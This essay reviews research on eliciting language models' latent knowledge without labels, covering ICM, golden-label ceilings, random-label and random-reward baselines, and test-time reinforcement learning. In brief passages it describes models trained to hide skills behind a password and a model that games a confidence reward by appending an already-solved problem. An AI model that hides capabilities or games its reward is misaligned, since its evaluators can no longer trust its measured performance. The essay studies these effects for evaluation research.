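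The claim for Alpaca is less clear. In the abstract, Wen and colleagues list it among the tasks on which ICM matches golden labels. In the introduction and results section, they claim a match only for mathematics and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca, where the zero-shot baseline was 50%, they say there that ICM beat training on crowdworkers' labels. Those labels contain errors, so beating them does not show that ICM reached the ceiling.

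#### The smaller model on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of the golden-label ceiling with Llama 8B and roughly matched it only with the 70B model. Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM improves as models become more capable, which would make sense because the method draws on knowledge already in the model. But two model sizes on one task are weak evidence for a trend, and the 8B model came within 1.1 points of its ceiling on mathematics.

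The shortfall seems to depend on the combination of model and task. The 8B model may have learned less about common misconceptions, in which case training on golden labels could add information that ICM can't. Or it may have learned the answers, but "true" may be a less obvious pattern to it than, say, "what people usually say". Both explanations predict the same shortfall. ICM can fail when the relevant pattern isn't obvious to the model. For example, it did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun.

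### Checks that the labels had not leaked

Wen and colleagues write that they were very skeptical at first, because the results seemed too good to be true and suspiciously close to those from training with real labels. To check that they had not accidentally trained on the golden labels, they repeated the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the examples into a new file without the labels and ran ICM on that file. One coauthor replicated the findings with different code on another base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

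These are good checks against programming errors, and the independent code is the strongest of them, because rerunning the same code could reproduce the same bug. They are less useful against information that leaks in through the experiment's design. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that part of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may come from leakage through the consistency rule; independent code that used the same rule would reproduce any such leak.

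The models could also have seen the answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not check this directly because they had no access to Llama's pretraining data, but they give several reasons not to worry. They turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into True-or-False tasks, which look different from the originals. They also cite evidence that Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, a sign that they had memorised the answers, while Llama models do not improve in this way. The data for their commercial assistant was not in the pretraining data of the model they used for it.

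They also argue that Llama's zero-shot scores are close to chance. This is the weakest of the reasons, because the case for elicitation is that a base model can contain far more knowledge than its zero-shot score reflects. A model that had memorised the answers but failed to identify the task from the prompt would score just as low. Examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning, would bring out the memorised answers.

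Memorisation would probably help the golden-label model too, so it wouldn't necessarily create a false match with ICM. But the match would then mean that ICM had recovered remembered answers, which a model cannot have for questions nobody has answered.

### The gender task measured again

The author-gender task was meant to resemble the situation that motivates this research, where a model outperforms the people who would have to supervise it. Wen and colleagues hired five annotators, who chose the right post in 60% of 100 test pairs. They then gave the model 48 pairs with the annotators' labels as examples. Only 53.8% of those labels were correct, and the model did much worse than with ICM's or golden labels. ICM's accuracy of 79.7% is almost 20 points above the annotators'. The annotators' figure has a standard error of about five points because it comes from only 100 pairs, but that is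 too small to explain the gap.

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues measured the floor and the ceiling again with the same 70B model. Zero-shot prompting, the floor, scored about 75%, ten points higher than in the original experiment. Many-shot prompting with golden labels, the ceiling, scored about 78%, two points lower. The gap between them shrank from 15.5 points to about 3.

They are not sure why, but think that differences in the prompt may be part of the reason. The prompts in the original experiments ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads, normally attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so a loose space at the end of a prompt is unusual except before numbers. Given "The capital of France is", the model continues with Paris, but with a space at the end it starts with a number. In the experiments, the model had to choose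 between True and False, so the space did not make the task impossible. Removing it generally improved zero-shot accuracy only slightly, so a ten-point difference probably has other causes as well.

Nobody knows what ICM would score under the new conditions. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce its results with the published code, so they had to take ICM's scores from the original paper. It is tempting to put the old 79.7% between the new floor and ceiling, but the PGR then depends entirely on whose numbers are used:

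| Floor | Ceiling | PGR for a score of 79.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 (Wen and colleagues) | 80.5 (Wen and colleagues) | 0.95 |
| 75 (Shrivastava and colleagues) | 80.5 (Wen and colleagues) | 0.85 |
| 65 (Wen and colleagues) | 78 (Shrivastava and colleagues) | 1.13 |
| 75 (Shrivastava and colleagues) | 78 (Shrivastava and colleagues) | 1.57 |

In the bottom row, ICM appears to recover about 1.5 times as much as golden labels do. This ratio is meaningless, because whatever changed the floor and the ceiling between the two experiments would presumably have changed ICM's score too. It is also very imprecise, because the new scores are rounded to whole points, and rounding alone would allow anything from 1.3 to 2.1. Only the top row compares three scores from the same experiment, and the replication calls its floor into question.

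If someone got ICM to run with the new prompts and it again scored 0.8 points below the ceiling, the PGR would be 0.73 instead of 0.95. With 1,000 test pairs and independent errors, the standard error of that PGR would be about 0.55. The floor and ceiling are too close on this task to distinguish a method that recovers everything from one that recovers hardly anything.

Simpler methods also reached the ceiling. Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label some examples, put those labels in the prompt, and had it label more. After one round of this, the model did as well as it did when prompted with golden labels. With random labels in the prompt, it scored well below its zero-shot result.

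The new floor also weakens the claim about superhuman skill. Wen and colleagues present the task as one where ICM brings out an ability that neither human labels nor the training of a commercial chat model can fully use. The base model does seem much better than people at guessing an author's gender, but it already beat the annotators by about 15 points when Shrivastava and colleagues simply asked it, and golden labels added only another three.

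The claim that ICM matches golden labels therefore rests mainly on mathematics and TruthfulQA, where the floor was low enough for the comparison to be informative. Canavan and colleagues now say that the claim holds "for small training sets". One of them, Fabien Roger, also coauthored the revised ICM paper.

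## Why training on golden labels is not a true upper bound

The restriction to small training sets matters because the ceiling rises with more golden labels. Each ceiling also comes from a single training recipe. For mathematics, Wen and colleagues trained all the weights of the 8B model with a learning rate of 0.00001 (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). For the 70B model, they trained only a small set of added weights and used a learning rate five times as high. The same models would probably have scored differently with another prompt or loss function, or with a rule for stopping early.

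The ceiling can therefore underestimate what the model already knows if the training recipe leaves some of that knowledge unused, or overestimate it if the labels teach the model something new. If the ceiling is too low, a method can match it without having elicited everything the model knows.

### Ten times as many labels

Shrivastava and colleagues got their ten-point gain from more golden labels by fine-tuning on the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which contain over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. They also gave the same extra examples, without the labels, to several simple methods in which the model trains on its own answers. Most of these methods did not improve, and some fell to about 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

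The collapse happened when the model kept relabelling examples between training steps. Shrivastava and colleagues prevented it by generating one fixed set of labels before training, but larger fixed sets still did no better than small ones. A plausible reason is that the model makes the same kinds of mistake on the extra examples as on the original ones. Adding more of its own labels would then repeat those mistakes, while adding more golden labels would correct them.

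Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on 30,000 examples, and say only that it might also fall behind. Based on their estimate of the compute ICM needs, labelling that many would take at least 450 million forward passes, about 140 times as many as labelling 2,560. The examples would also not fit in the prompt, though the version of ICM that uses fine-tuning instead of a long prompt might work.

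Round numbers close to the mathematics results illustrate how much the gap and the PGR can depend on the number of labels. With a floor of 48, a method at 77 and a ceiling of 78, the gap is one point and the PGR is 29/30, or 0.97. If more labels raise the ceiling to 88 but the method stays at 77, the gap is 11 points and the PGR is 29/40, or 0.73. If the method also improves with more data, for example to 84, the PGR is 36/40, or 0.90. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth for ICM.

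The right ceiling depends on the question. Comparing ICM with training on golden labels for the same 2,560 examples tests whether ICM's labels are as good to train on as correct ones. A developer deciding whether to pay for labels would want to know the score from training on 30,000 golden labels. Neither score isolates what the model knew before training.

### Accuracy against the number of labels

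In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how accuracy depends on the number and quality of labels. They set hypothetical prices of one dollar for a golden label and ten cents for a weak label, produced by a small model. For each budget, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels, then on golden ones, and looked for the best mix. In a variation, they also put two weakly labelled examples in every prompt. The table gives the average accuracy on three common-sense judgement tasks.

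| Budget in dollars | Weak share of labels in the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70 | 75 |
| 257 | 90% | 77 | 77 |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82 | 84 |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87 | 88 |

At the largest budget, the best choice was to buy only golden labels, about 4,100 of them. Without the two examples, no mix costing $1,025 or less got above 82%, including golden labels alone. A ceiling set by training on a thousand golden labels would therefore have been at least five points too low on these tasks, and the table doesn't show that accuracy had stopped rising at 4,100.

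At the smallest budget, the model learned more from hundreds of weak labels than from a few dozen golden ones. The weak labels came from a small model trained on 8,000 golden labels, so the experiment simulates cheap annotators rather than a setting without labels. Still, it shows that a model trained on golden labels can perform worse than the same model trained on more labels of lower quality.

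### How a method can beat the ceiling

Published methods have sometimes scored above their ceilings, as Shi and colleagues' 70B model did on GSM8K. Unless such a result is due to chance, the method had some advantage that the ceiling run lacked.

An unsupervised method may have the advantage of more data. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of chatbot replies, labelled either by ICM or with the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses in production. With 5,000 pairs, ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the human-supervised model also got 5,000 labelled pairs, ICM was only slightly ahead for Haiku and fell behind for Sonnet. So for Sonnet, whether ICM beat the reference depended on how many labels the reference got. The reference here used human labels rather than golden ones, but the number of labels matters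 for both.

Extra data can help even if its labels are poor, because errors may average out. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's brand from a photograph, where a weak teacher relies on the car's design and a strong student uses the logo. The teacher's mistakes come from the design, so they resemble random noise for a student that uses the logo, and random noise has less effect as the number of examples grows.

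Their theory puts numbers on this for linear models. The strong model uses d_s features, the weak model uses d_w, and the two overlap in d_o of them. There are n examples with golden labels, which contain a little random noise of variance σ², and N further examples that the teacher labels. If both models can represent the task almost perfectly, the expected errors are approximately:

- weak teacher: σ²·d_w / (n − d_w − 1)
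- student trained on the teacher's labels: σ²·[d_o + (d_s/N)·(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)
- strong model trained on the n golden labels: σ²·d_s / (n − d_s − 1)
- strong model trained on golden labels for all the examples: σ²·d_s / (n + N)

In one of the paper's simulations, d_s is 100, d_w is 200 and d_o is 10. With n = 300 and N = 10,000, the errors are 2.02σ² for the teacher, 0.12σ² for the student, 0.50σ² for the strong model trained on 300 golden labels and 0.01σ² for the strong model trained on 10,300. If the 300-label model is the ceiling, the student's PGR is 1.25, and the teacher's labels seem to bring out more than golden labels can. If the 10,300-label model is the ceiling, the PGR is 0.95, and the student's error is still about twelve times the ceiling's. In the last formula, doubling the number of labels halves the error, so no finite number of labels gives the best possible score.

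Tuning can also give one side an advantage. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, including two examples in the prompt added five points at the smallest budget in their table and one point at the largest, where the uncertainty was also about a point. If someone added such examples only to a label-free method's prompts, they would wrongly credit the gain to the method. Mallen and Belrose also checked accuracy on held-out labels during training and kept the best version of the model. A golden-label run can always do this, but a label-free method has no trustworthy labels for deciding when to stop.

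An important setting for a probe is which layer of the language model supplies its activations. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, and used the same layer for the supervised probe that served as their ceiling. This keeps the comparison simple, but the supervised probe might have done better on a different layer, in which case the ceiling is too low.

Averaging several models can also raise accuracy, because their mistakes partly cancel. Some of Canavan and colleagues' methods combine 128 or 256 probes, while their ceiling is a single supervised probe. These ensembles only partly overcame the difficulties in the study's test datasets. If an ensemble did outperform a single supervised probe, a fair comparison would require an ensemble of supervised probes.

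Golden labels can even be useless if they are all the same. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and in some experiments every training sequence was safe. A supervised probe then learns nothing about malicious commands, even though its labels are correct. With Llama 70B, the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained only on comparisons of numbers, had an 87% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, while no other method exceeded 75%. With Llama 8B, its chance was only 67%, so it is not a dependable alternative.

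### Labels that tell the model something new

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible without labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, filtered so that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. The golden label always marks that poem as better, as if the person asking liked poems about the sun. Llama 70B had to judge which poem was better from a prompt that did not mention this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

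Golden labels should make this task easy, since the model only has to look for one word. If they raised accuracy to 98%, the gap to ICM would be about 48 points and ICM's PGR would be about zero. Yet ICM would not have missed any ability the model already had. The model can recognise the word "sun", but it has no information about whether this person cares about it. Stating the preference in the prompt would probably close most of the gap without any labels.

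A model may need very few labels to learn which of its existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", for which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. If a model could give any of them, one example may be enough for it to learn which kind of answer the questioner wants. For the poems, a model that treated 1,024 possible preferences as equally likely would need at least ten golden labels to identify the right one, because each choice between two poems can at best halve the possibilities.

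One of Canavan and colleagues' tests, which mixes mathematics solutions with political opinions, is similar. A method is supposed to score the opinions halfway between true and false. The ceilings learn this from their labels, because the few-shot prompt marks opinions as "indeterminate" and the supervised probe trains on a target of 0.5 for them. The label-free methods aren't told how to score opinions. One can argue that a method that detects truth should be unsure about opinions without being told, which would make a gap here more worrying than on the poems. But some of the gap may come from how the experimenters chose to score opinions.

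Training on labels can also teach a model a new skill. On two of the harder test sets for reward models, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the models Wen and colleagues trained scored close to chance, while the version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues are not surprised that unsupervised methods fall behind on some tasks, because these methods can only use abilities the model already has. That would explain the result, but the gap would be the same if the model had the ability and ICM failed to elicit it.

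### Separating elicitation from teaching

#### The shape of the learning curve

A few labels should bring most of the improvement if the model already has the skill, but improvement should take more labels if they have to teach it. Donoway and colleagues illustrate the slower case with a task that depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, where each training example contains one piece chosen at random. With 100 pieces, a model would need about 519 examples on average to see every piece at least once. The model can learn more per example as it approaches that point, then learns less because further examples mostly repeat what it has seen.

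Excess description length is meant to show, in bits, the difference between eliciting a capability and teaching one. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that, when training elicits a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. The measure shows a different pattern when training teaches a capability.

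Mallen and Belrose argue that their own tasks are mostly elicitation. Training on a few dozen or a few hundred labelled questions often enabled the model to answer new questions on unrelated subjects, whose answers it could hardly have learned from the training examples. They think the best explanation is that pretraining had already given the model approximate answers and fine-tuning made it output them.

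This argument is persuasive for the first part of the curve but less so for the last few points of accuracy. The first few hundred labels may elicit a skill, and the next few thousand may improve it. The ten-point gain from the larger training sets in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, but two training-set sizes are too few to show the shape of a curve.

A slow rise in performance does not prove that training taught the model a new skill. Mallen and Belrose gave their Llama models a new output layer with random weights, so the models had to learn how to report an answer even if they already knew it. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format can produce rapid early gains unrelated to the skill, and they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The measure in bits also depends on the training algorithm, so it cannot show how much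 a model knows independently of the training method.

Model size makes the curves harder to interpret. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 1,024 golden labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70B model's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. But GPT-4o mini had already been chat-trained and kept its original output layer, and both may have made its knowledge easier to elicit.

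The poem task is a problem for every test of this kind. Accuracy would probably rise sharply after a few golden labels, and in a sense that would be elicitation, because the model could already find the word "sun". But no label-free method could have revealed that this was the word to look for. A steep curve is therefore evidence that the model had the skill, but not that the right skill could have been identified without labels.

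#### Ceilings with little room for teaching

Another approach is to limit how much the model can learn from the golden labels, for instance by putting only a few of them in a prompt. The score with such a prompt is a reasonable lower bound on the model's existing knowledge.

A ceiling based on a few golden examples can be too low. On mathematics, 16 golden examples in the prompt gave about 68%, while fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 77.0%, so a ceiling based on the 16 examples would have been about nine points too low, allowing for some differences in the prompts. ICM used no golden labels, so unless information leaked in some other way, the model already had most of what it needed to reach 77%. A label-free method's score is therefore a lower bound on latent knowledge, and the dispute is about the gap between the best such score and the score with many golden labels.

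An experiment can also allow plenty of labels but restrict which weights they can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its reference. If each weight has 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is enough to point the model towards a task but not to store many new facts, so most of the gain probably comes from knowledge the model already had. Closing the other half of the gap might require teaching the model something new, or it might only require elicitation that changes more than 100 weights.

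#### Matching data and compute

When the golden-label model is trained on exactly the examples that the method labelled, a difference in the amount of data cannot explain a gap between the two models. Wen and colleagues matched the examples in this way for their fine-tuned comparisons on mathematics and TruthfulQA, but they did not match compute. ICM runs the model very many times to choose its labels before fine-tuning begins. A golden-label run with the same total compute could try several learning rates or average several trained models.

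Matching alone cannot separate elicitation from teaching, because the golden labels still contain information that the method's labels may lack. It is more useful when experimenters repeat the comparison at several training-set sizes. If the gap is small with 100 labels and grows steadily up to 30,000, the labels may be teaching the model something. If the gap is large with 100 labels and stays the same as more are added, it is more likely that the method failed to elicit a skill the model already had, or that the prompt left out part of the task, as with the poems.

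#### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

With ordinary models, experimenters have to infer latent knowledge from the same kinds of training they want to evaluate. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues avoid this in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by training language models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to bring out those capabilities without the password.

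The score with the password is a much better ceiling for this purpose, because the model reaches it without further training or golden labels at test time. Suppose a model scores 30% without the password and 80% with it. A label-free method that reaches 75% has recovered 45 of the 50 hidden points. If fine-tuning on golden labels reaches 85%, the extra five points suggest that the training added new ability, or that the password did not bring out all the ability the model already had.

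A forum summary of *The Elicitation Game* reports that fine-tuning worked best at eliciting the models' hidden skills. Few-shot prompting worked fairly well, as did prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer. Activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs, was not effective. For these models at least, a ceiling set by fine-tuning is closer to the hidden skill than one set by prompting.

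Experimenters know how well a password-locked model can do only because they trained it to suppress the skill. A skill that a base model learned in pretraining but does not use on a given prompt may be easier or harder to elicit than one suppressed this way. A method that recovers most of a password-locked skill could therefore still miss much of an ordinary base model's mathematical knowledge.

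## How close simple methods and random labels come to the ceiling

A label-free method that reaches the ceiling shows that the model's knowledge can be elicited without labels, but not that this particular method was needed. A method that uses much less compute might have scored just as high. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this for ICM, which puts examples in the prompt, removes contradictions between labels, reuses the model's own labels, may label easy examples before hard ones, and searches for labels that predict one another. They dropped the search, which takes the most compute, and built simple methods from the other ingredients.

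### ICM without the search

The simplest of these methods, random few-shot prompting, puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the 70B model within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 13 points on TruthfulQA and about 10 on mathematics.

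On mathematics, accuracy with random labels peaked at about 61% with four examples, while 16 golden examples gave about 68%. Zero-shot prompting must have scored about 51%. Random labels, which contain no information, therefore closed roughly 10 of the 17 points between the zero-shot floor and the few-shot ceiling, for a PGR of about 0.6.

Another method enforces ICM's consistency rule. The model judges every solution zero-shot, and if it accepts several conflicting solutions, only the one it is most confident about keeps the label True. Suppose it gives three conflicting solutions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being correct. Without the rule, all three would be labeled True, and at least two of those labels would be wrong. The rule makes a general tendency to answer True much less harmful, because the labels depend on which solution the model rates highest.

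Fine-tuning on these consistent zero-shot labels almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and mathematics, but not on TruthfulQA. The model had to relabel the examples as training went on. With one fixed set of consistent zero-shot labels, it did significantly worse on the small training sets.

Shrivastava and colleagues applied the rule only to training examples when they compared methods. Each problem in the mathematics test set has one right and one wrong solution, so applying the rule there would turn every judgement into an easier choice between two solutions. In practice, someone using the method may have only one solution to judge.

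Bootstrapping, the method that reached the ceiling on author gender, starts with examples that the model has labelled zero-shot. Eight of these go into the prompt with their labels, the model labels more examples, and up to 128 of those go into the final prompt. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of prompting with golden labels. On mathematics, accuracy didn't improve much without at least two rounds, and Alpaca had little room for improvement. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points. Starting from random few-shot labels instead of zero-shot ones made little difference.

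In a variant of bootstrapping, the model keeps only the labels it is most confident about, 64 True and 64 False out of 512. This was tried because ICM may work by labelling easy questions before hard ones. The variant helped after one round on TruthfulQA, where the most confident quarter of the zero-shot labels were significantly more accurate than average. With more rounds, it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three tasks.

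These methods are also much faster. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, while ICM took hours to label 256. On mathematics and Alpaca, then, a small gap to golden labels is weak evidence that ICM's search helps. The search could have helped more on TruthfulQA, although part of ICM's accuracy there may come from leaked labels.

The comparison with ICM is less certain than the comparison with golden labels, because Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's scores. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before all 256 examples had labels. On author gender, accuracy rose to about 65% and then gradually fell to about 60%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

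A probe inspired by mutual predictability also often came very close to the supervised ceiling, and did about as well as CCS. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to both methods looking for a direction that separates the examples into two clearly distinct groups. Looking for such a direction is apparently often enough to find the truth on ordinary datasets.

### What random labels leave in the prompt

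A randomly labelled example still contains most of the task. In the mathematics prompts, each example consists of a problem, a worked solution and a one-word verdict. From a few of these, a base model can infer that the text is a list of judged solutions and that the next word should be True or False. The prompt lacks only the link between good solutions and the word True, and a model that can already distinguish good solutions from bad ones may supply it.

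Shrivastava and colleagues refer to earlier work in which examples improved a base model's performance regardless of how good their labels were. This is part of the reason ICM starts with random labels, for which Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Min and others. Recognising the task was not enough on mathematics, though, where the last seven points depended on the labels being right.

Random labels can also hurt performance, as they did on author gender. In the original experiment on that task, the human labels in the prompt were hardly more accurate than a coin toss, so the "human supervision" baseline was close to a random-label baseline. Its low score is therefore little evidence of how well competent human labels would do.

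The stray space at the end of the original prompts also lowered random few-shot accuracy, and by more than it lowered the zero-shot floor. Anyone who tested random labels with those prompts would have underestimated them and credited ICM with a larger lead. Wen and colleagues did not include random labels among their four main baselines.

### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

The same question arises when models write solutions instead of judging them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In mathematics, the program usually compares the final answer with a known correct one. The model trained with these ground-truth rewards is the ceiling, and the same model before training is the floor.

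Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the ground-truth rewards with steadily worse ones. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of the problems before they trained it.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 1 |
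| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | 0.93 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 | 0.83 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 0.74 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 | 0.47 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss achieves a PGR of 0.74 here, which would look like a success for a label-free method. The probability of a reward had little effect on the final gain. When each answer had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, the model still improved by 15 to 20 points, though at a different speed.

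Two other model families, Llama and OLMo (an open model whose training data is public), mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. OLMo improved significantly only with correct answers.

#### How a coin toss can train a model

Most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to come from writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems for which it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. During training with any of the poor rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the total improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

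No training is needed to bring out much of this. Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, half of the gain from ground-truth rewards. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama lacked the skill to answer this way.

It is harder to explain why random rewards would strengthen the habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same question, so random rewards push both good and bad answers up as often as down. Shao and colleagues think random rewards still strengthen the habit because of clipping, a limit on how far the probability of a word can move in one round of training.

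Suppose the limit on changes to a word's probability is 20% in either direction. Once the probability has risen by more than that, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still do. Once it has fallen by more than that, only rewards have an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to pull words that have strayed back to where they started. But a word that started with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would exceed 1, so it gets pulled up after a fall but never down after a rise. Over many rounds, what the model already did often becomes even more frequent. With this clipping switched off, random rewards produced improvements in only some runs, by chance.

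#### The dispute over the explanation

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate and lists three explanations, including memorisation, which Wen and colleagues suspected in Qwen. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that poor rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

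Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, suggest this. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the experimenters changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

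The remaining explanation in the review is that any sufficiently capable model may improve with random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats clipping under random rewards mainly as changing how varied a model's answers are.

Later experiments make it hard to argue that the effect is limited to Qwen or to code. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama improved with poor rewards on only two kinds of task, and it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random pieces of text. When the gibberish came with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, accuracy on real held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was sharply different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

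That model could not have learned any mathematics from random text or random rewards. The instruction prompted it to work in a useful way, and training made it do so more often, much as random labels in a prompt help a model recognise its task. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the original Qwen result as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The cause matters less for the use of the ceiling, because most of the improvement on MATH-500 did not come from the correct answers, whether training brought out stored answers or a habit of writing code.

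Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's performance fell once half were wrong. A label-free method tested only on Qwen could therefore do well on mathematics even if most of its labels were wrong.

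### Confidence and majority votes as rewards

Random rewards are a control, but some researchers propose other rewards without labels as a training method. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Levine and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own confidence as the reward. At each word, the method measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, then averages this over the answer. Answers with a higher average get higher rewards.

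They trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection and compared the results with training on correct answers:

| Model and test | Before training | Confidence reward | Correct answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 1.16 |
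| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, MATH | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2 7B SFT, MATH | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 0.97 |

The gains for Llama and OLMo are good evidence that the method does not depend on Qwen, but they are much smaller than those for the smallest Qwen model. Correct answers also helped Llama and OLMo only a little. In the top two rows, the gaps to the ceiling on GSM8K are almost the same, at 3.6 and 3.4 points, but the PGR is much higher for the smaller model because its floor is almost zero.

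Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, and its performance got much worse. This supports their claim that confidence contributed something. The result is consistent with the success of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since Shao and colleagues had found that smaller models were less likely to benefit.

Models can easily learn to exploit a reward based on confidence. When a fixed copy of the original model scored confidence, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. Using the current model's own confidence prevented this in Zhao and colleagues' runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that training on confidence still collapsed in longer runs with 1,024 training problems.

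#### Training on the test questions

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use test-time reinforcement learning to train a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times. The method takes the most common answer as the label, rewards every answer that matches it, and recomputes the labels as the model improves.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on others, so the model did more than adapt to particular questions.

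Majority votes can be useful even when they are often wrong, because a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the model gives ten answers to a question whose correct answer is 15. It answers 12 three times, 15 twice, and five other numbers once each. The vote makes 12 the label, so the three answers of 12 wrongly get a reward and the two answers of 15 wrongly get none. The five other answers rightly get none, so half of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

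The 92% figure slightly overstates the quality of the rewards, because whenever the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round in this way, and proposes checking answers with outside tools. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

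Zuo and colleagues compare test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) with two ceilings. The first is the majority-vote accuracy of the model before TTRL. The trained model beat it by more than 20 points in one experiment, so it is not a true upper limit. The second comes from reinforcement learning on the test questions with their correct answers, which they call leakage. TTRL came close to the second ceiling on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

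This is an odd ceiling because a model that trains on the test answers for long enough could in principle memorize them, so the ceiling's height depends on when training stops. The comparison shows only whether majority votes are as good as correct answers for improving on these 500 problems.

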